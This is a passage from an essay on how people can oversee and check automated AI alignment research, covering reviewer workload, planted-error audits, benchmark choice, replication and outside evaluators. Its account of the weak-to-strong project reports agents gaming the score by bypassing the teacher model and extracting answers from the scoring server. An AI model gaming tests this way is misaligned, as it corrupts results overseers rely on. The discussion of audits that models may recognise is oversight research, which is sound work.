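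Reviewers can't avoid the agent's influence completely, because the agent chose the question, the experiment and often the graphs. One compromise is to show reviewers the agent's evidence but hide its verdict. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, this did not lead to over-reliance. On the cases where the AI was least confident, its evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the hidden verdict was right, and made little difference when the verdict was wrong. Showing people two AI arguments for opposite verdicts neither helped nor harmed. Because the benefit of the evidence disappeared with practice, a team that adopts this method should retest it every few months.

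A research report would be harder to divide up, since its title and abstract usually state the result. The reviewer would need to start with the question, the method and the raw data. If this adds an hour to a 4-hour check, a team can check only 80% as many reports in the same time. To find as many errors as before, it has to raise its catch rate by a quarter, for example from 48% to 60%. The experiments make such a rise plausible but don't show that it would happen with research reports.

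Reviewers may also resist forcing designs. The workers in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment rated these designs as more complex, though they did not clearly trust or like them less. Those who trusted or liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) cites the same experiment as evidence that users gave their lowest ratings to the most effective steps, and treats it as an open question whether such steps work for AI-written text. A developer that chose review software by asking reviewers what they preferred could easily choose the wrong one. Under a deadline, reviewers can also defeat the procedure by writing "looks fine" and opening the report.

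### Workload, rotation and paid time

Some evidence supports limiting how much people review, but it doesn't establish how many research reports they should review per day. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for aviation security research, explains that performance on tasks with rare targets often declines within half an hour. It also cites a study in which airport screeners with a high workload detected fewer planted threats after ten minutes. Reading a scientific report is much more varied than watching a conveyor belt, so reviewers probably do not need a break every ten minutes. The finding that time pressure increases an AI's influence on pathologists is more relevant, and it supports giving reviewers enough time for each report, even if they then review fewer.

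A limit on how much people review fails if the developer still expects an approval for every report. Reviewers will either skim the excess or let it build up until a deadline forces somebody to approve it without checking it. The developer has to allow a third status besides "approved" and "rejected", such as "unchecked", for reports nobody has opened.

The evidence for rotation is weaker. Screeners at the European airport changed positions about every 20 minutes, but Buser and colleagues did not compare them with screeners who stayed in one position. In research, moving reviewers to a different agent or topic every few weeks would at least bring in people who had not approved the agent's last fifty reports. The new reviewer may still have heard that the agent is reliable, and will need time to learn the subject. Losing experience could reduce accuracy substantially. In Jain and colleagues'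 experiments, unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% as the same pool of people became more practised. It therefore makes sense to rotate slowly and to keep one experienced reviewer in place when a new one arrives.

No experiment in this literature directly supports paying for checks that find nothing. The argument for doing so is that organisations cut work whose benefits they cannot see. LIGO is an encouraging exception. Hundreds of scientists spent months on a signal that turned out to be fake, and the LIGO Scientific Collaboration called the exercise "extremely successful". A developer could similarly set aside a fixed number of hours for audits and judge auditors by how thoroughly they worked. It would need to look at the work itself, because auditors can fill the hours without checking carefully.

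Two other practices are useful only as complements. Naming one person who is responsible for each approval shows who has to answer questions, but a signature does not show that the signer understood the report. AI critics, systems that look for flaws in other systems' work, can draw attention to errors that people would miss. Jain and colleagues describe one critic that beat individual people but could not help a team of people and AI do better than the AI alone. Critics may also make the same mistakes as the research agent, so reviewers should check a report just as carefully when a critic finds no flaws.

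### A week for ten reviewers

The following schedule is an untested illustration. Ten reviewers each work 40 hours a week and together receive 500 results. A 4-hour check of every result would take 2,000 hours, five times the 400 they have.

| Job | People | Work in one week |
|---|---|---|
| Load-bearing results | 3 | Deep audits of one or two results, continuing for as many weeks as necessary |
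| Random deep audits | 1 | 4 audits of 10 hours each, 2 of approved results and 2 of results nobody has opened |
| Sorting and planting | 1 | 3 minutes on each of the 500 results to see what depends on it (25 hours), and 2 planted errors (10 hours) |
| Ordinary checks | 5 | 40 reports at 4 hours each, 2 of them with planted errors |

Each person on ordinary checks spends 32 hours a week reviewing eight reports and the remaining 8 hours writing up problems and discussing disagreements. For each report, they record a first judgement before reading the agent's conclusion. The person who plants the errors does no ordinary checks that week. People change jobs every few weeks, but anyone on a load-bearing audit stays until it is finished.

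The sorter also records which results later work relies on. Any result that becomes essential to later work moves to the first group, even if somebody approved it months ago.

After ten weeks, the team will have reviewed 20 planted errors and 380 real reports, as in the example at the start. If it finds 12 of the planted errors, its catch rate is about 60%. If it also finds 9 real errors, it can estimate that about 4% of the real reports were flawed. After half a year, it will have reviewed about 50 planted errors, enough to estimate its catch rate to within roughly 13 percentage points. It will also have completed about 100 random audits, half of them on approved work.

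When reviewers miss a planted error, a log of the files they opened will help the team decide whether to give them fewer reports or better tools.

Even with this schedule, reviewers leave about 460 of the 500 results unopened. If 4% of those are flawed too, about 18 flawed results go unexamined every week. The developer may be able to use unopened results for minor decisions or as ideas for further work. But before any of them supports a decision to deploy a new model, it needs a proper audit or a test that relies less on a reviewer's judgement, such as a replication.

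## How can conclusions be made to depend less on reviewers?

A good test can expose a wrong result even if an inattentive reviewer approved it. Two projects Anthropic published in 2026 show how much AI agents can do once people have turned a research question into a score, and how much still depends on human judgement.

### Nine agents and one score

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In the main task, the weak and strong models judged which of two chatbot replies was better.

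The agents tried to raise a score known as the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is what the student achieves if it learns from the correct answers instead. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible accuracy is 80%, a student that is right 75% of the time scores 0.75.

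Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. In five more days, the agents reached 0.97 for about $18,000. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) also reports that people needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' solutions than devising them would have taken. This is encouraging for a plan that relies on solutions being easier to evaluate than to invent.

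The comparison was uneven, though, because the agents worked for 800 hours in total and could submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked. This let them use their test scores to choose between methods, so some of the 0.97 may be luck.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On maths questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On coding questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had tried hard to make the tests difficult to game, but they predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

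Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Neither account gives a catch rate, so readers can't tell how many tricks went unnoticed. The usual safeguard is a held-out test, which uses material the agents have not worked on. But on maths and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on held-out questions, presumably because those questions contained the same patterns.

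A stricter test is to try a method on an entirely different task. The agents' best method for judging chatbot replies scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still twice the human result. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code.

Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. The company's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as a weaker one that had scored 0.78. Someone who read only the summary would wrongly think that the best method had failed to transfer.

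### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's August project, the earlier example of early-stage automation, was broader. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes and checked the score.

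For each failure, the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, so an agent could not win by doing well on one and neglecting the others. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%.

The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how somebody scores a task). Chen and colleagues then tested the methods in three further ways:

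- **A held-out benchmark.** The agents' computer accounts could not read it. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten failures.
- **Larger models.** The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals.
- **Simulated audits.** An AI auditor invented a scenario and tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversations of one, three or five turns. The trained models were safer in almost every case.

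These results are encouraging, and the audits are probably the best evidence because nobody had used them to select a method. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged the audits, so the audits could miss the same problems that the Claude agents miss.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

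The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents could learn from every attempt. The agents' result was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 3 points, the winner would look about 8 points better than it was. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed a check on the model's general capabilities and scored above zero, so the agents had very little to beat.

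The comparison also depends on whether it uses average or best results. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20% for the average human proposal. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues sensibly don't treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that agents can search through many methods and people can refine the promising ones.

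In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 proposed training data to fix an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This experiment is closer to what the plan for automated alignment requires, because a weaker model helped align a stronger one. But the agents were now trying to improve the audit score itself, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

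### Where judgement comes back

Chen and colleagues argue that work of this kind is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" determines whether a fix works. They are partly right. A benchmark applies the same test to the 150th method as to the first, even after a run of good results.

But people still have to choose the benchmarks. Before accepting one, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 responses from a model. They checked that the official answers were right and that the questions provoked the behaviour they wanted to study. If all 25 answers were right, up to about 11% of the answers in the whole benchmark could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. A mistake in choosing a benchmark would affect every method the agents tried.

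Choosing the held-out benchmark also took judgement. Chen and colleagues decided that it should test the same mechanism as the other benchmarks. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms, so their deception result concerns only lying under pressure. This is a reasonable decision, but someone who reads that the method "generalises" could easily think the result covers both.

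A further experiment shows how much can depend on these choices. The researchers had a team of agents improve a single prompt-injection benchmark, then tested the winning method on three others:

| Benchmark | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The one the agents tried to improve | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent, the official held-out benchmark | 69.4% |

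Two of the three benchmarks showed that the method did not work generally. If the researchers had relied on the held-out benchmark alone, they would have concluded that it did.

People must also foresee the ways a model could score well without becoming safer. When Chen and colleagues ran the project on larger models, they added checks for four of these ways. For example, a model that produces nonsense is rated harmless because its output contains nothing objectionable, and a model can seem safer by refusing more requests. Such a list will probably be incomplete, because the agents in the weak-to-strong project used tricks that nobody had foreseen.

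Even a sound benchmark leaves people to decide what a score implies. Chen and colleagues' audits rated behaviour from 1 to 10, with 1 the safest. If 1 counts as perfect, the audit results convert to the same scale as the benchmarks:

| Failure | Gap closed on the benchmarks | Audit rating before and after | Gap closed in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 79% | 8.7 → 2.1 | 86% |
| Deception | 82% | 7.5 → 5.7 | 28% |

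The two fixes have nearly the same benchmark scores, but the deception fix achieved much less in the audits. The two scales measure different things, so 28% isn't a corrected version of 82%. Still, a developer that saw only the benchmarks would have no reason to trust one fix less than the other.

The agents' later progress is also hard to interpret. On both failures, a method from the middle of the rankings did about as well in the audit as the winner. Chen and colleagues offer three explanations. There may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, the small models may be unable to get much safer, or progress may be continuing too slowly to detect with four audited methods per failure. Each explanation would call for a different next step, and the scores can't show which is right.

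The fixes also weakened the models more than the headline suggests. A method passed the capability check unless a model became clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. All ten winning methods passed, yet all ten models got worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Someone had to decide how large a loss would count, and the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

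A benchmark therefore replaces many small judgements with a few large ones. This is worthwhile if people spend the time they save on the large ones, for instance by examining hundreds of questions instead of 25. Benchmarking does not help with failures that have no benchmark, and Chen and colleagues point out that some dangerous failures may be too rare or too new to have one.

### Predictions made in advance

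People can judge a result more reliably if they have said beforehand which outcomes would count against the theory being tested. Suppose a theory of dishonesty implies that a certain fix will also stop a model from exaggerating its successes. Before testing this, the researchers record an 80% chance that it will happen if the theory is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. If it happens, the result favours the theory by 4 to 1. If they had been ready to explain any outcome afterwards, the same result would be almost no evidence for the theory.

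Chen and colleagues' agents did part of this. Before training a model, an agent wrote a short paper explaining its method and why it might work, and the system locked the text. A monitor also checked that the code matched the paper. This kept agents from inventing a rationale once they had seen the score. But the papers did not include a predicted outcome, so people could still interpret the result however they liked.

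Registered predictions protect least against flaws in the experiment itself. If test questions have leaked into the training data, a prediction of high scores will come true for the wrong reason. A 10% chance of a flaw that always produces the predicted result would weaken the evidence in the example from 4:1 to about 3:1.

Agents can also make predictions with very little effort. If they registered one for each of the 1,601 methods in the August project, and each had a 5% chance of coming true by luck, about 80 would come true that way, so somebody has to count the failures as well. This is easier with agents than with people, because agents' logs record every failed attempt, while Wen, Qiu and colleagues note that human researchers usually publish only what worked.

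### Repeating the work with other models

Replication tests whether a second team gets the same result when it redoes the work. A matching result is weaker evidence the more likely the second team is to repeat the first team's mistake.

Suppose that 10% of results are flawed, and that a sound result replicates 90% of the time. The chance that a result is still flawed after a successful replication might then be:

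| Who repeats the work | Chance of repeating the flaw | Chance that a replicated result is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the same model, with the same method | 80% | 9% |
| A different model family, with the same method | 40% | 5% |
| A separate team, with a different model and method | 10% | 1% |

The inputs are invented, but the August project gives some reason to expect little from copies. In its work on sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique. The agents could read one another's results, which probably encouraged this. In a test on another failure, starting five agents from five different human ideas increased the variety only for about the first 20 methods.

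Replication has become much cheaper. The whole weak-to-strong project cost about $18,000, and Anthropic released the code for both projects, so an outside team could repeat either with a rival company's model.

Someone still has to interpret a failed replication. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that the method did not help Claude Sonnet 4, and they suspected the problem was how they had extracted the model's preferences, since they had tried only a very simple technique. They may be right, but researchers who explain away every failure like this will never learn that a method doesn't work.

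Successful replication can mislead too, because two teams that use the same flawed measure of honesty may get the same wrong result. At least one team should therefore choose its own measure, even though this makes any disagreement harder to explain.

### Mapping the assumptions

To find out whether two results could fail together, people need a record of what each one assumes. A Bayesian belief network is a formal version of this record, a diagram in which each point is a claim with a probability and arrows run from each assumption to the conclusions that depend on it. Bowkis and colleagues mention a 2020 proposal to use these networks in safety cases.

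A safety case might rest on honesty tests, simulated audits, and measurements of the model's internal activity, any one of which would be enough to support the conclusion. If each has a 10% chance of being worthless, independently of the others, the chance that all three are worthless is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now somebody draws the network and notices that the tests and audits both assume the model cannot tell when people are testing it. If that assumption is false, both fail. The chance that all three lines fail is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

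A second person adds an arrow from the assumption about testing to the internal measurements, because a model that can recognise tests might also be able to disguise its internal activity. If the assumption about testing is false, there is a 50% chance that the internal measurements are worthless too. The chance that everything fails is now 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, which is fifty times the original estimate, although nobody has changed their opinion of any single line of evidence.

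The map also helps a developer decide what to investigate next. In this example, the developer would learn more by investigating whether the model can recognise tests than by running another hundred audits. Chen and colleagues tried to check something similar when they trained larger models, rejecting any method that made a model show more signs of knowing it was being audited. But a judge could count only the signs that appeared in the conversation, so a model that recognised the audit without showing it would have passed.

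A network's weak point is that it contains only the arrows somebody thought to draw. Before the second person spoke up, the diagram looked complete, but its answer was too low by a factor of five. The probabilities are also hard to supply. A conclusion that depends on ten assumptions, each either true or false, can need a separate probability for each of 1,024 combinations. Experts can simplify this, but each simplification is another judgement about which assumptions are related.

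### Putting the parts back together

Another approach is to break a hard judgement into easier ones. In AI debate, two agents argue opposite sides of a question until they reach a specific point that a person can settle. Other schemes have people or agents answer a tree of smaller questions and combine the answers to resolve the original one.

Debate works best when the argument is a chain of logical steps. If every step is sound, so is the conclusion, and a critic can defeat the argument by finding just one bad step. A person can then judge a long argument by examining the single step the two sides dispute.

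Each part of an overall safety assessment gives a probability, and the parts are related, so the assessment is not a chain of this kind. In the example with three lines of evidence, a person could examine each line separately and correctly conclude that it had a 10% chance of being worthless, but the total risk could still be 0.1%, 1% or 5%. The ten-paper calculation went wrong for the same reason.

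A developer could add a question about how the parts are related, but someone would have to consider all the parts together to answer it, which the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that current schemes cannot evaluate an overall safety assessment. They also point out that some of the smaller questions will stay fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to the next model.

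Breaking up a judgement is still useful if people answer the smaller questions more accurately than the original one, and a debate might reveal a shared assumption. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on sets of related events whose outcomes people already know. That would at least show whether agents can combine related probabilities when somebody can check the answer.

### Experts who disagree

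When a question stays fuzzy, a developer can at least collect opinions in a way that preserves disagreement. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately and anonymously, so a junior researcher can contradict a senior one without either knowing who the other is. They then see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can revise their own over several rounds.

Averaging reviewers' answers, like adding more reviewers, does not remove a bias they share. Suppose ten experts estimate a risk, each with a typical random error of 20 percentage points and a shared bias of 15 points toward optimism. Averaging reduces the random error to 20/√10, or about 6 points, but leaves the 15-point bias unchanged, and the experts may feel more certain because they agree.

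Agreement in the last round can also come from conformity, so the first-round answers are worth keeping. If half the experts began at 1% and the other half at 30%, a final consensus of 10% hides that split, which is the most useful information they gave. Asking each side what result would change its mind could suggest an experiment to test the disagreement.

Bowkis and colleagues mention the Delphi method, better training for judges and better reviewing software as ways to improve human judgement. They think such measures will probably not be enough, because people's ability to judge these questions is limited even when the process is well organised.

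### A few studies in place of thousands

Bowkis and colleagues' most unusual proposal is "compactification". An agent would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies, designed to contain as much as possible of the earlier findings. A separate agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the original conclusions. Better predictions would produce a higher score, and developers could train agents to improve that score.

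People could then audit the new studies deeply, which they could never do for thousands of reports, and they would have fewer related results to combine. Compactification is more ambitious than asking an agent to pick out the most important papers, where people would have to trust the agent's choice. The compactification score gives some evidence of how much the agent left out.

However, the score measures whether the new studies match the old conclusions, not whether those conclusions are true. If 1,000 papers share a false assumption, a perfect compactification will reproduce the mistake in five. People could read all five closely, so they would be more likely to notice the mistake, but only if it is one they can recognise.

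A high score can also hide an important omission. If the second agent correctly predicts 95% of 1,000 conclusions, it gets 50 wrong, and the overall safety assessment may depend on one of them. The score should therefore give more weight to the results the assessment depends on most, which again requires knowing which results those are. The second agent should also come from a different model family. Otherwise, shared assumptions may let it guess the first agent's conclusions even when the new studies do not support them.

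Nobody has yet shown that compactification works. A developer could test it on a field with a well-known history by giving an agent the papers from before an important correction and checking whether the agent's new studies make the mistake easier to find.

### Outsiders inside the companies

All of these methods leave some judgement to people, so it matters who they are. Outside evaluators do not share the company's deadlines and have not spent months approving its agents' work.

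In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that month, in which developers promised to work with external auditors or evaluators.

In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026), more than 100 researchers and others set out what would make such evaluations credible. They wrote that evaluators should control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depends on their findings. Companies should use several organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differ. Those explanations would keep disagreements visible, much as a record of the first round does in the Delphi method.

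Anthropic has begun to keep its promise. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) says that the company has started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

Accenture fits the open letter's conditions poorly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. These ties give Accenture a reason to want its findings to please Anthropic, though they don't show that the findings will be wrong.

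OpenAI has done less than Altman pledged. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than employee-level access. He adds that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

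Work on safety cases has also made some progress. Anthropic's Risk Reports serve a similar purpose, and METR reviewed several of them over the past year. Outside reviews are valuable because they can examine how a developer combined its evidence, which no benchmark measures. However, the developer can limit what the public learns from a review, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's November assessment.

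Outside evaluators can become complacent too, especially if they stay for years and rarely find anything. They may also depend on the company's own agents to search its records. Since METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, a blind spot there could affect its assessments of both companies' models.
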